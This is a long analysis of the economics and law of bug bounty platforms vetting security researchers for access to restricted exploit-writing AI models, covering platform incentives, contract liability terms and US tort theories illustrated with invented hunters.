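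Sprague's account of the market suggests that the motive may be weak for the best hunters. She argues that AI makes routine findings less valuable but is less reliable at spotting flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. In HackerOne's 2026 survey of researchers, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Sprague has a commercial interest in the crowd of hunters, so her view deserves somewhat less weight. But if she is right, a platform would do best to give its best hunters the strongest models and leave routine work to software.

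### The approval test

These pressures conflict, and a simple calculation can show which is stronger. Suppose a hunter applies for one year of access to a restricted model. Let *b* be the total value of the approval to everyone, including the hunter, the platform, its customers and the people who use the software the hunter helps repair. Let *H* be the harm if the hunter misuses the model, and *q* the probability of misuse.

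The approval brings a benefit of *b* and an expected harm of *q* × *H*. It is worthwhile if the benefit is greater, which means:

*q* < *b* / *H*

The platform has its own version of this sum. It gains *v*, the extra income from the hunter's work after the cost of handling it. Its exposure, *E*, is what it can expect to lose if the hunter does commit misuse. A platform that cares only about money will approve the hunter if:

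*q* < *v* / *E*

Its exposure depends on how likely it is to get the blame and how much the blame would cost:

*E* = *d* × (*L* + *R*)

Here *d* is the chance that someone traces the misuse to the platform, *L* is what the platform would then have to pay, and *R* is the business it would lose. Liability caps can keep *L* small even when the misuse does great harm.

The platform is too permissive if *v* / *E* is greater than *b* / *H*, and too strict if it is smaller. Equivalently, it is too permissive if its share of the benefit (*v* / *b*) is larger than its share of the harm (*E* / *H*). A platform that gets 4% of the benefit and bears 2% of the harm will approve too many people, while one that gets only 1% of the benefit for the same share of the harm will approve too few. Showing that a platform profits from approvals, or that a scandal would hurt it, is therefore not enough to show whether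 it is too permissive or too strict.

The test leaves out conscience. Many people who run platforms have spent their careers defending computer systems and would hate to help a criminal, so they may refuse a hunter even when the platform would expect to gain overall from approving them. But an AI developer cannot easily check how strong that reluctance is, or whether it would last through a bad financial year.

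### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that giving a hunter access for a year is worth $10,000 to everyone combined and that misuse would do $5 million of harm. Approval is then worthwhile if the hunter's chance of misusing the access is below $10,000 / $5,000,000, or 0.2%.

Suppose too that the model helps the hunter earn an extra $2,000 in bounties, and that handling the reports costs the platform nothing extra. With a 20% fee, the platform gains $400. If the hunter misuses the model, there is a 50% chance that someone traces the misuse to the platform, which would then pay $50,000 and lose $150,000 of business. The platform's exposure is 0.5 × ($50,000 + $150,000), or $100,000. Its cutoff is $400 / $100,000, or 0.4%, which is twice the right cutoff.

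Now suppose the customer negotiates a 5% fee, so the platform gains only $100 from the same work. The total value of the approval doesn't change, because the customer keeps the difference. But the platform's cutoff falls to 0.1%, half the correct level. The table shows the expected gain or loss from approving hunters with different chances of misuse.

| Chance of misuse | Everyone together | Platform that gains $400 | Platform that gains $100 |
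|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | +$7,500 | +$350 | +$50 |
| 0.15% | +$2,500 | +$250 | −$50 |
| 0.3% | −$5,000 | +$100 | −$200 |
| 0.5% | −$15,000 | −$100 | −$400 |

Both platforms make the right decision about the safest and the most dangerous hunters, but each gets some of those in between wrong. If 300 hunters with a 0.3% chance of misuse applied to the platform with the 20% fee, it would approve them all and expect to gain $30,000, while everyone together would expect to lose $1.5 million. The platform with the 5% fee would refuse them, but it would also refuse hunters with a 0.15% chance of misuse, who are worth approving. A platform that charges a flat fee, as YesWeHack does, might be even stricter, since it gains little from any single hunter's work.

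### How exposure could change the result

The result depends heavily on how much business the platform would lose. The assumed $150,000 is less than a third of one HackerOne subscription at list price. If a scandal cost the platform $1 million in business instead, its exposure would rise to $525,000. Even with the 20% fee, its cutoff would fall to about 0.08%, which is much too strict. A platform with a few large customers who care about vetting might be in this position.

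Exposure could also be lower than it looks, because customers may react mainly to the first scandal. Suppose a platform has already approved 1,000 hunters, each with a 0.3% chance of misuse, and half of all misuse gets traced to the platform. The chance of at least one scandal during the year is about 78%, so one more approval can cause the first scandal only in the other 22% of cases. If a second scandal would lose the platform no further business, its exposure from the extra hunter falls from $100,000 to about $42,000, and its cutoff rises to nearly 1%. A platform could thus become less careful as its brokerage grew. But customers might instead forgive one scandal and leave after the second, which would make the platform more careful after the first.

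If misuse would do $50 million of harm rather than $5 million, the right cutoff falls to 0.02%, but the platform's cutoff stays at 0.4% unless its exposure rises too. Its exposure may rise somewhat, since a worse attack attracts more attention, but a company cannot lose more than it has. Bugcrowd has raised about $180 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE. An attack that did billions of dollars of damage would far exceed that sum, so beyond some point further harm would no longer affect the platform's decision.

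### Spending on checks

The test so far treats the chance of misuse as known. In practice, a platform has to investigate a hunter by calling past customers, reading old complaints or paying for a background check. Its incentive to do this is much weaker than its incentive to choose a sensible cutoff.

Suppose a check would reduce the chance that an approved hunter misuses access by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the example, this avoids 0.1% of $5 million in expected harm, or $5,000 per hunter across everyone affected. The platform itself avoids 0.1% of its $100,000 exposure, or $100. If the check costs $500, the platform will skip it, even though its total benefit is ten times its cost.

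The platform's cutoff was wrong by a factor of two, but the platform undervalues the check by a factor of 50. It ignores most of the harm in both cases, but with the cutoff it also ignores most of the benefit, which partly cancels the error. The fee doesn't affect how much the platform undervalues the check, so the error is as large for a platform that gains $100 per hunter as for one that gains $400. The platform can therefore be too strict and too careless at once, refusing many honest people on very little evidence.

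A check can also be valuable by clearing an honest hunter whom the platform would otherwise refuse. This is worth up to $10,000 to everyone in the example and up to $400 to the platform with the 20% fee, a smaller gap but still 25 to 1.

Raising the platform's exposure does not easily correct both its cutoff and its incentive to check applicants. With the 20% fee, an exposure of $200,000 would give exactly the right cutoff, and a bond forfeited after misuse could supply the extra $100,000. But the check would then be worth only $200 to the platform, still far too little. The platform would value the check at the full $5,000 only if its exposure were $5 million. It would then refuse anyone with more than a 0.008% chance of misuse (about 1 in 12,500), unless its own gain from each approval also rose. An AI developer would probably do better to specify the checks and pay for them separately.

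### What nobody has measured

The formulas are easy to use, but most of the inputs are missing. Nobody appears to have published the rate at which approved hunters misuse restricted models, and even a careful count would take a long time to establish it. Among 1,000 hunters, one would expect two cases a year if each had a 0.2% chance of misuse per year, and four if each had a 0.4% chance. But the lower-risk group would still produce four or more cases about one year in seven by chance, and some cases would never be detected.

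The total value of an approval and the harm from misuse are also unknown, and both probably vary enormously. A hunter might find nothing, or might repair a flaw in software that millions of people use. A criminal might copy one clinic's records, or might shut down a hospital network. An average harm of $5 million could come from a thousand attacks that each cause about that much, or from 999 harmless attacks and one that causes $5 billion. The platform's limited assets would matter far more in the second case.

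No one yet knows how much business a broker would lose after a scandal, or how often anyone would trace misuse to the broker. The chance of tracing misuse depends largely on the logs. If the platform can hide which hunter sent a request, that chance may be well below the 50% in the example, which would also reduce the platform's exposure.

The platform's own gain is the easiest input to measure. Some hunters already have access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access, and HackerOne knows what each hunter has earned on its platform. If it asked which hunters had access, it could compare their earnings before and after they got it with those of similar hunters without access, then subtract the cost of checking the additional reports. These tiers are weaker than the models a broker would offer, so the result would probably underestimate the gain. An AI developer could still ask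 for the figure before signing a contract.

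## Reading the platform's terms on responsibility for hunters

A platform's exposure depends partly on what it would have to pay if a hunter it approved did harm. No platform appears to have published terms for brokering access to restricted models, so the best guide is platforms' existing terms for selling security testing. An AI developer that bought a vetting service without negotiating would probably get similar terms.

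The comparison covers HackerOne, Bugcrowd, YesWeHack, the Belgian platform Intigriti, and Synack, an American company whose own employees and contractors test customers' systems. All five revise their terms from time to time. HackerOne's new customer terms took effect on May 11, 2026, and leave its fee to the order form, whereas the 2024 version stated a default of 20%. Bugcrowd had at least four versions of its customer terms during 2025, one of which lasted only six days. Anyone with a dispute therefore needs the version that applied at the time.

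### The hunter's status

Bugcrowd calls hunters independent contractors. HackerOne, YesWeHack and Intigriti avoid the term, and Synack counts contractors among its own personnel.

The label a platform gives hunters matters because a company is more likely to be held responsible for people who do its work. If a builder subcontracts the wiring to an electrician, the homeowner can complain to the builder about it. Most platforms therefore describe hunters as people who work for the customer or for themselves.

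HackerOne goes furthest in separating itself from hunters. Its *Community Member Terms and Conditions 2025* (2025) states that each hunter is "NOT an employee, contractor, or agent of HackerOne". Under its *General Terms and Conditions* (2024), hunters are not subcontractors either, so they fall outside HackerOne's commitments to review its subcontractors' quality and security and bind them by contract to its own standards. The only agency relationship is the one in which hunters appoint HackerOne to collect reward money for them.

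YesWeHack says that hunters are not its employees, subcontractors or "sub-processors" (firms that handle personal data on its behalf). The last exclusion matters because YesWeHack accepts full liability to the customer when a sub-processor breaches its data protection duties.

Under Intigriti's *Researcher Terms & Conditions*, hunters act independently and not as agents, representatives, partners or employees of Intigriti or the customer. The *Legal FAQ* says they are not subcontractors either, because Intigriti does not carry out penetration tests and so has no such work to subcontract.

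Bugcrowd calls each hunter an independent contractor "for whom Bugcrowd is not responsible". In June 2022, it described hunters as "independent contractors of Bugcrowd" and did not disclaim responsibility for them in that clause. It has since dropped "of Bugcrowd" from the definition and added that hunters are not its personnel or subcontractors. The most likely reason is that the old wording made hunters sound too much like Bugcrowd's own workers.

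By contrast, Synack's *Master Service Agreement* (2025) defines its personnel as the "employees and contractors performing the Synack Services". The agreement does not mention hunters, but Synack sells testing, so the natural reading is that outside testers count as personnel. This is closer to the terms of a conventional testing firm such as Pentest People (2024), whose liability clause covers the acts of its employees, agents and subcontractors.

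Bugcrowd also has a much stricter contract for contractors who work on its behalf. Its *Service Provider Agreement* requires them to run criminal and employment checks on their staff, carry insurance, keep records that Bugcrowd can audit twice a year and cover Bugcrowd's losses from their neglect. The *Standard Disclosure Terms*, which hunters accept, have no equivalent requirements. Hunters agree to stay within a program's scope, keep what they learn confidential and take responsibility for everything that happens on their account.

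### Trusted but not endorsed

The platforms' marketing gives a different impression. Bugcrowd's *Trust Assurance Data Sheet* promotes "trusted hackers" and says the company's vetting "goes beyond what most organizations do for their own employees". In an offer to British public bodies, YesWeHack (2025) describes even its public programs as open to "vetted ethical hackers". The same document repeats that YesWeHack is not liable if a hunter breaks the rules.

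HackerOne tells customers that it does not endorse any hunter, that neither reputation rankings nor customers' reviews of hunters are endorsements, and that customers choose hunters at their own risk.

A platform can vet hunters without guaranteeing their conduct, just as a university can award a degree without promising that the graduate will be honest. But an AI developer would be paying for the vetting. If the platform recommended a hunter like Mara under HackerOne's present wording, it would already have said that the recommendation was not an endorsement.

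A customer also cannot rely on promises made in marketing. HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Synack each state that the written agreement is complete, which is meant to exclude anything said in brochures or sales calls. Bugcrowd's contract does include its rule that only vetted hunters get private invitations, so a customer could enforce that rule if Bugcrowd invited someone it had never vetted. But the contract does not specify what the vetting involves, so a very light check might be enough to comply.

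### What the platform promises about the work

HackerOne promises that its services will match the order form and that qualified personnel will provide them professionally. Hunters are not its personnel, so these promises give customers little assurance about them. HackerOne also promises to comply with its own documentation in all important respects. A customer might argue that this covers the published rules for invitations, which exclude hunters with conduct violations.

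However, the remedy for a broken promise is weak. The customer must complain within 30 days of the failure, and HackerOne must then redo the work or make reasonable efforts to correct it. If HackerOne skipped a background check in January and the hunter stole data in June, the deadline would have passed months earlier. A customer that complained in time would still get only the missing check.

Bugcrowd promises to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to ensure that its services meet a professional standard, and it defines those services to include hunters' testing. It therefore has to make some effort to see that hunters behave professionally, even though it is "not responsible" for them. Bugcrowd could meet this standard and still have a hunter misbehave. The promise would help most where Bugcrowd had ignored an obvious warning.

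Synack promises more directly that it will perform the services professionally and as the work order describes. If its contractors perform those services, a customer has to prove only that the work fell below that standard, not that Synack was careless in choosing the contractor.

YesWeHack promises to make reasonable efforts to provide its services with care, but it defines those services as access to the platform and what the customer buys from YesWeHack itself. It describes its role in a bug bounty as introducing hunters to the customer. Intigriti offers identity checks and screening as extra services, but its customer contract does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what standard it promises to meet.

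### Whom a harmed customer may sue

Under HackerOne's terms, a customer harmed by a hunter can claim only against that hunter, unless HackerOne has agreed otherwise in writing. YesWeHack likewise accepts no liability for hunters who break the rules. It also requires customers to give up the right to sue hunters who follow the rules. If a permitted test crashes a customer's server, the customer may therefore have nobody to claim against.

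Intigriti also disclaims liability for hunters, but it does more to help customers pursue them. Customers can directly enforce the terms that hunters accept, even though the customers did not sign those terms. Hunters may use pseudonyms, but Intigriti will reveal a hunter's real name if a customer claims the hunter caused damage. If the customer and hunter cannot settle, Intigriti can appoint a committee of five independent security professionals to mediate.

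Bugcrowd's terms do not limit customers to suing the hunter, so customers can still bring a claim against Bugcrowd for its own failures. Synack's customers would normally bring a claim against Synack, because it agreed to provide the testing.

A right to sue a hunter may be worth very little. The hunter could live in a country where a court order is hard to enforce, and few individuals could cover the losses from a serious breach. Some hunters are minors. Intigriti accepts them from the age of 16 with a parent's permission, and HackerOne accepts them if their parents agree to the terms.

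### Liability caps and excluded losses

The terms also limit what a customer with a valid claim against the platform can recover, by excluding certain kinds of loss and capping the total for the rest.

All four platforms with public customer terms exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses. These exclusions cover much of the cost of a typical attack, such as sales lost while a business cannot trade and the expense of rebuilding its records. HackerOne also excludes computer damage and system failure.

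All four also cap liability for the remaining losses at roughly the fees the customer paid over twelve months. Bugcrowd counts only payments for its "Hosted Service", meaning the platform and related software, so money set aside for bounties probably does not raise the cap. YesWeHack counts the twelve months back from the claim, which the customer must bring within two years of learning of the problem.

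The exceptions to the cap differ more. YesWeHack and Synack lift it for their own gross negligence (roughly, extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct, but still exclude liability for lost profits and lost data. Bugcrowd lifts it for breaches of confidentiality, while HackerOne's public terms list no exceptions. Intigriti's cap for customers is unknown, but its hunter terms cap its liability to a hunter "or to any third party" at €1,500 per claim and per year.

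If a platform vetted hunters free of charge in exchange for access to a model, a liability cap set at twelve months of fees would be zero, leaving the AI developer with no protection. New services can also have lower caps. HackerOne limits its liability to $100 for features it labels experimental, so a developer joining a trial of a vetting service should check whether the service has that label.

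### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, usually claims by outsiders. HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Synack all promise to protect the customer against claims that the platform's technology infringes a patent or copyright. None makes a similar promise about break-ins by hunters.

Customers promise more. Under Bugcrowd's terms, the customer covers claims that testing was unauthorised. This is reasonable, because the customer grants the permission and should know whether it has the right to. HackerOne's customers cover claims arising from anything that HackerOne or hunters do at the customer's request. HackerOne also makes the customer responsible for deciding which tools hunters may use, which would presumably include AI models. If a bank allowed hunters to use a restricted model and a test also affected the bank's hosting company, the hosting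 company might sue HackerOne, which could then argue that the bank must pay.

Synack asks the most of its customers. When its testers work on a third party's system, the customer must cover that party's claims against Synack or its personnel, even for amounts above Synack's own liability cap.

Synack's *Product Specific Terms*, last updated in March 2026, partly reverse this for some customers that buy its AI services. The customer accepts the risk when Synack's personnel or AI agents exploit a flaw with permission, except to the extent that Synack causes the damage by seriously breaching its duty to stay within the agreed scope. None of the other public terms comes as close to making a platform responsible for a tester who goes outside that scope.

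### Ending a hunter's access

HackerOne can remove any hunter at any time without notice. Intigriti can suspend an account immediately, for instance if it suspects bad faith or a false identity. YesWeHack can suspend a hunter who breaks its rules or those of a program, and its customers can withdraw an invitation themselves. Synack's customer agreement does not cover the removal of individual testers.

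These clauses allow HackerOne to remove hunters but do not require it to, so a customer cannot easily complain that it kept a suspicious one. For a restricted model, the developer would also need to know about the removal. Otherwise, a hunter suspended from the platform could keep using the model.

### The terms side by side

The table gives the versions that appear to be current as of early December 2026.

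| Platform | Terms and date | Status of hunters | Promise about hunters' testing | Cap on a customer's claim | Main exceptions to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Customer, May 2026; hunter, March 2025; general, July 2024 | Not employees, contractors, subcontractors or agents | None | 12 months' fees | None listed |
| Bugcrowd | Customer, December 2025 | Independent contractors for whom it is not responsible | Reasonable efforts to ensure professional work | 12 months' payments for the platform | Confidentiality, indemnities |
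| Intigriti | Hunter, undated; legal FAQ, early 2024 | Independent; not employees, agents or subcontractors | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| YesWeHack | Customer, version 7.0, January 2025 | Not employees or subcontractors | None | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, infringement |
| Synack | Customer, October 2025; product terms, March 2026 | Contractors count as personnel | Professional performance | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities |

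### A claim for $2 million

Suppose a retailer pays a platform $60,000 a year, not counting bounties. A hunter invited to the retailer's private program copies the customer database and deletes the original. The retailer loses $1.4 million in sales and data and spends $600,000 on investigators and emergency repairs, for a total loss of $2 million. Assume the $600,000 counts as direct loss, although the platform's lawyers would probably dispute some of it.

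Under HackerOne's terms, the retailer can claim the $2 million only from the hunter. If HackerOne had also skipped a check that the order form required, the retailer could ask it to do the check. For another breach by HackerOne itself, such as an employee leaking the retailer's passwords, the retailer could recover up to $60,000.

The retailer would have to show that Bugcrowd did not make reasonable efforts, perhaps because it ignored earlier complaints about the hunter. The retailer could then recover up to $60,000 if all its fees were for the platform. It might also argue, more ambitiously, that Bugcrowd broke its promise to prevent the disclosure of confidential information it receives. The cap does not apply to that promise, and Bugcrowd treats data inside the customer's systems as confidential. Bugcrowd would answer that it never received the data, because the hunter took it directly.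 If the retailer won anyway, it could recover the $600,000 but not the lost sales or data.

YesWeHack would owe nothing for the hunter's conduct. It might owe up to $60,000 for carelessness in its own services, and up to $600,000 if it had been grossly negligent.

The retailer would have its best chance of recovering money from Synack, because it could argue that stealing and deleting a database is not professional testing. If that argument succeeded, the retailer could recover up to $60,000 without examining how Synack chose the tester. Gross negligence by Synack would again raise the limit to $600,000. We can't estimate the amount recoverable from Intigriti without its customer contract.

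| Platform | Platform did nothing wrong itself | Platform was careless | Platform was grossly negligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | $0 | $0 for poor service, beyond redoing it; up to $60,000 for other breaches | Same as for carelessness |
| Bugcrowd | $0 | Up to $60,000; perhaps $600,000 for a breach of confidentiality | Same as for carelessness |
| YesWeHack | $0 | Up to $60,000 | Up to $600,000 |
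| Synack | Up to $60,000 | Up to $60,000 | Up to $600,000 |
| Intigriti | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

These figures are based on the terms as written, but a court might not apply them that way. They also exclude claims by third parties, such as the shoppers whose details the hunter copied.

In most of these cases the retailer recovers at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss. The limit would be the same if the hunter had done $20 million of damage. In the exposure formula, *L* therefore stops rising once the harm passes a fairly small amount, at least for claims by customers.

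### The case for the disclaimers

These terms have some justification, because platforms do not direct the work. The customer sets the scope and the rules, and hunters choose their own targets and hours. Intigriti emphasises that it does not monitor or control what hunters do on a program, and that customers can choose which hunters take part. The customer also knows what its systems are worth and can back them up or exclude the most sensitive ones from the program.

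If each customer had a 1% chance per year of a $2 million loss caused by a hunter, full liability would cost the platform an average of $20,000 per customer a year, a third of the retailer's fee. The platform would have to raise its prices sharply or refuse hunters without a long record. Newcomers would suffer most, and customers would not hear about the flaws those newcomers might have found. Caps of about a year's fees are also common in software contracts, and the caps in HackerOne's, Bugcrowd's and Synack's contracts limit what the customer owes as well.

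But this defence works much better for testing than for vetting. A platform can make sure that someone reads the complaints on file about a hunter before inviting them, even though it cannot control what the hunter then types. HackerOne runs some programs on the customer's behalf, and its software selects candidates for invitations. YesWeHack offers to track hunters' activity by routing it through a private network. Under full brokerage, the platform would make the approval decision itself, so it could hardly argue that the decision was someone else's. A platform could reasonably refuse liability for everything a hunter does and still accept it for checks that it promised and did not carry out.

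### Negotiated contracts

Large customers often negotiate their own terms, and the platforms' public terms allow for this. A written agreement between the parties overrides HackerOne's public terms, and its rule that customers may sue only the hunter explicitly excepts anything HackerOne agrees to in writing. A separate master agreement overrides YesWeHack's terms. Intigriti "strongly advises" customers to use its own contract, but this wording does not rule out negotiation.

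AI developers probably have more bargaining power than most customers, because platforms want both to run their bounty programs and to have access to their models. OpenAI may already have much better terms with Bugcrowd than the public ones, and the same may be true of Anthropic and HackerOne. An outsider judging an arrangement should therefore ask for the signed agreement, or at least its clauses on vetting, liability caps and indemnities.

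Whether a promise binds a platform can also depend on which document contains it. An order overrides Bugcrowd's standard terms only if it expressly changes them for that program. Bugcrowd and YesWeHack both disregard extra terms in a customer's purchase order. A developer that wants a platform to check every hunter's complaint history should get that promise in the signed agreement, because an email from the sales team would probably not be binding.

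## Finding where the law goes beyond the terms

A disclaimer binds only those who agreed to it, and the victim of a hunter's attack usually hasn't. The platform's liability cap does not limit claims by a hospital that has never dealt with the platform, or by the hospital's patients. But they still need a legal basis for making the platform pay for someone else's crime, and finding one is much harder than avoiding the cap.

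No court appears to have decided whether a bug bounty platform must pay for an attack by a hunter it recommended. The general rules an American court would start from are mostly settled, but how they apply to a platform has to be inferred. These rules come mainly from state courts and differ between states. Many courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law on civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is not a statute, and a state can reject any part of it.

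### An attack on a hospital

Jonas, another invented hunter, has found dozens of serious flaws. Two customers have complained that he broke into servers outside the agreed scope. The platform's staff decided the first complaint was a misunderstanding and never read the second. They tell an AI developer that Jonas is trustworthy and that they have no concerns about his conduct. The developer then gives him his own account on a model that writes exploits.

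Jonas uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, locks its records and demands a ransom. The hospital turns ambulances away for nine days, and one patient reaches another hospital too late to avoid permanent brain damage. The attack costs the hospital $6 million in lost income and recovery costs. Jonas has almost no money, so the patient and the hospital both consider suing the platform.

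### Liability for what the hunter did

An employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees cause while doing their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A company that hires an independent contractor usually does not have to pay for harm the contractor causes, although there are many exceptions.

Courts decide whether hunters are employees by looking at how the two sides actually work together, especially how much control the company has over the work, so the platform cannot settle the question by what it calls hunters in its terms. Even if a court decided that Jonas was an employee, the platform would probably not be liable for his attack on the hospital, because he acted for his own profit and employers rarely have to pay for crimes so far removed from the job. The patient and the hospital would do better to show that the platform itself was careless. They would have to prove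 that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed in that duty and that the failure caused their injury.

### Negligent selection

Under section 411 of the Restatement, a company must take reasonable care to choose a competent and careful contractor for work that could physically harm people if done badly. If it does not, anyone physically harmed as a result can sue it.

In *Alonzo v. Menholt* (2024), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted negligent selection as a valid claim, as most states do. A farm had hired a local business to haul sugar beets, and the business's driver crossed the centre line and seriously injured another driver. He had a suspended licence and several convictions for impaired driving, but neither the farm nor the business had checked his record. The court split evenly on whether a jury should hear the case, so the lower courts' dismissal stood.

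The court explained that a company must check a contractor more carefully when the work is dangerous and needs special skill, as writing exploits does. The harm must also come from the same weakness that made hiring the contractor careless. Jonas's victims could meet that condition, because the complaints were about breaking into systems without permission. If customers had complained only about his badly written reports, the victims could not rely on the platform's failure to read those complaints. North Carolina requires much the same. Under its model jury instruction, from the UNC School of Government, jurors decide whether the contractor was already unfit when hired and whether the company knew or should have known it.

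The platform recommended Jonas but did not hire him to do this work, which weakens the claim. The claim would be more plausible if he had damaged a system during a test the platform had commissioned from him.

The patient might also sue the AI developer for choosing a careless platform. In the Minnesota case, the trial judge thought the farm was responsible only for its choice of contractor, not for the driver the contractor then hired. A judge on the first appeal disagreed and would have let a jury decide, because the farm had hired a friend without knowing whether he was careful. A developer that never asks how a platform vets hunters would be in a similar position.

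### Negligent entrustment

Section 390 covers people who hand a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it, such as a man who lends his car to a drunk friend. The claimant must show that the defendant supplied a chattel (a movable physical object) and knew or had reason to know that the user was likely to create an unreasonable risk of physical harm, and that such harm followed.

Two of these conditions are hard to meet here. A login is not obviously a chattel, although a court might extend the rule to software. The second difficulty is that the developer supplied Jonas's access, while the platform only recommended him. The claim would be stronger under full brokerage, because the platform would supply the access.

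"Reason to know" is also a narrower test than it sounds. It covers conclusions that a sensible person would draw from the facts they have, but does not require them to look for more. The platform's staff had read one complaint and had the other on file, so the two sides would argue about whether that was enough to give the platform reason to know. A platform that collected no complaints would be safer under this rule, which unfortunately gives platforms an incentive not to collect them.

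### Checks carried out for someone else

Section 324A fits vetting better. It applies to anyone who agrees to perform a service for someone else, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. If a building's owner hires a firm to inspect a lift and the firm misses a cracked cable, an injured passenger may be able to sue the firm despite having no contract with it.

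The passenger must also prove one of three facts: the firm's carelessness increased the danger, the firm had taken over a duty that the owner owed to passengers, or somebody relied on the inspection and suffered harm as a result.

Reliance is the most promising argument for Jonas's victims. If the developer skipped its own checks because the platform had vouched for him, the platform's mistake removed a protection that strangers would otherwise have had. The platform would answer that the developer made the final decision and should have investigated too. The victims would find it harder to show that the platform increased the danger, because many courts compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had offered the service. The remaining argument depends on whether a developer owes strangers a duty to choose its users carefully, which no court seems to have settled.

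The contract between the developer and the platform could therefore matter to people who never signed it. If the developer promises in it to repeat every check, a victim will find it harder to prove reliance. But if the developer then approves every name without checking any of them, the victim has a good argument against the developer.

### Misleading recommendations

Section 552 covers false information that a business carelessly gives others to guide their transactions. It allows claims for purely financial loss, but only by people who justifiably relied on the information and belonged to the limited group it was meant for. The hospital never saw the recommendation, so it almost certainly cannot claim under this section. The developer relied on the recommendation and could claim its own losses, such as the cost of investigating Jonas's account, but it is also the party most likely to have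 accepted a liability cap.

Victims who suffer physical harm can instead use section 311, which does not require them to have seen the false information. The closest precedent for a platform's recommendation is the California Supreme Court's *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist.* (1997). Officials at several school districts had written glowing references for Robert Gadams, a former employee, although they allegedly knew of complaints about his sexual misconduct with pupils. One wrote that he "wouldn't hesitate to recommend Mr. Gadams for any position!" Another school hired Gadams as vice principal, and a 13-year-old pupil there said he molested her.

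The court ruled that the pupil could sue the districts for fraud and negligent misrepresentation. People who write references owe strangers a duty not to misrepresent someone's character if doing so creates a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury. The districts argued that their letters contained no false statements because they did not mention the complaints, but the court called the letters misleading half-truths. Because the districts had praised Gadams without reservation, they had to disclose the facts that qualified the praise.

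Jonas's patient could make almost the same argument. The platform told the developer it had no concerns, although it had two complaints on file. The argument would be strongest if someone had read both and hidden them. A platform whose staff never opened the second could say it made an honest mistake, but section 311 also covers people who carelessly fail to check whether their information is accurate.

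This route has limits. The California court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so it assumed the pupil's allegations were true. It also said that a former employer could avoid liability by disclosing everything, or by confirming only basic facts such as dates of employment. A platform that confirmed only that Jonas's passport was genuine would therefore be much less likely to be liable than one that praised him.

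Courts in other states are divided. New Mexico's Court of Appeals recognised a similar duty in 1999, but the California judges cited rulings from New York and Michigan that went the other way. One of the New York rulings dismissed a claim over a recommended teacher because someone else had decided to hire him. A platform that only recommends hunters would surely make the same argument. The judges contrasted these cases with one against an employment agency, which had allegedly said that military officials had verified a job seeker's innocent explanation for his rape conviction. A platform that falsely reports a completed background check would be in much the same position as that agency.

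### Proving that the approval mattered

The platform would probably argue first that Jonas's crime, not its own carelessness, caused the harm. Somebody else's deliberate crime often ends a defendant's responsibility, but not when the risk of that crime is the reason the defendant had to be careful. Criminal misuse is the main danger that vetting is supposed to prevent. The court in *Randi W.* found the alleged assault foreseeable even though another school had decided for itself to hire Gadams.

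It would be harder to prove that the platform's mistake made a difference. The patient must show that the developer would probably have refused Jonas if it had known about the complaints. Records of how the developer treated other hunters who had faced similar complaints would be good evidence. If it had approved nine out of ten of them, the claim would probably fail.

The patient must also show that Jonas would probably not have succeeded without the restricted model. He might have used a public model, bought an exploit from criminals or guessed an administrator's password. The developer's logs are essential evidence. The patient has a strong case if the logs show the model building the exploit step by step after Jonas had failed for a week, but almost none if he asked it only to tidy up a working program. OpenAI found a wide gap between its specialised and general models, which would support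 the claim that access mattered. But that gap is an average over many tasks and would not prove that Jonas needed the specialised model for this attack.

Even if the patient wins, a jury may divide the blame among Jonas, the platform, the developer and the hospital, which might have failed to fix an old flaw. In some states the platform would pay only its own share, but in others it might also have to pay Jonas's.

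### Money lost without physical harm

Most cyberattacks cost their victims money without injuring anyone, and American negligence law rarely lets people recover purely financial losses from someone they had no dealings with. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that had lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. Courts fear that liability would otherwise have no clear limit, since one attack on a hospital can affect its suppliers, its insurers and a nearby café.

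Sections 311, 324A, 390 and 411 all deal with physical harm. The patient's brain damage clearly qualifies, and so would a machine that the attack burned out. The hospital's lost income does not, and whether deleted or locked data counts as damaged property is still open to argument. The law firm Severson describes a case about a label certifying that poultry came from humanely raised chickens, in which the buyer could not use section 311 because she or he had suffered no physical injury.

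The table gives a rough judgment of each route in Jonas's case. None of the ratings is settled law.

| Route | Injured patient | Hospital's $6 million | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for the hunter's acts | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Jonas acted for himself |
| Negligent selection (§411) | Unlikely | Very unlikely | The platform did not hire him for this work |
| Negligent entrustment (§390) | Unlikely, but better under full brokerage | Very unlikely | A login may not be a chattel |
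| Negligent service (§324A) | Possible | Unlikely | Proving that the developer relied on the vetting |
| Misleading recommendation (§311) | Possible in some states | Unlikely | States disagree about references |
| False business information (§552) | Almost impossible | Almost impossible | Neither relied on the recommendation |

In the exposure formula, the amount the platform would have to pay, *L*, therefore has a low cap for customers but no contractual cap for an injured stranger. A single brain injury could cost several million dollars. But a platform can still expect to pay nothing after most attacks, because most victims lose only money.

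### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information somebody else provided. It would plausibly protect a platform that merely displayed Jonas's own profile or customers' reviews of him. It probably would not protect the platform from claims over its statement that it had no concerns about him, because the platform wrote that itself.

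A federal appeals court made a related distinction in 2016, in *Doe v. Internet Brands*. A woman said two men had used a modelling website to lure and rape her, and that its owner had known about them but not warned users. The court held that Section 230 did not block her claim, because she was not asking the owner to remove anything its users had posted. Jonas's patient could likewise argue that the claim is about careless vetting rather than publishing.

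The law is less certain about automatic rankings. If an algorithm put Jonas at the top of a list because of his points, the platform could argue that it was only arranging other people's information. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether such recommendations are the service's own speech.

### Recent law on AI

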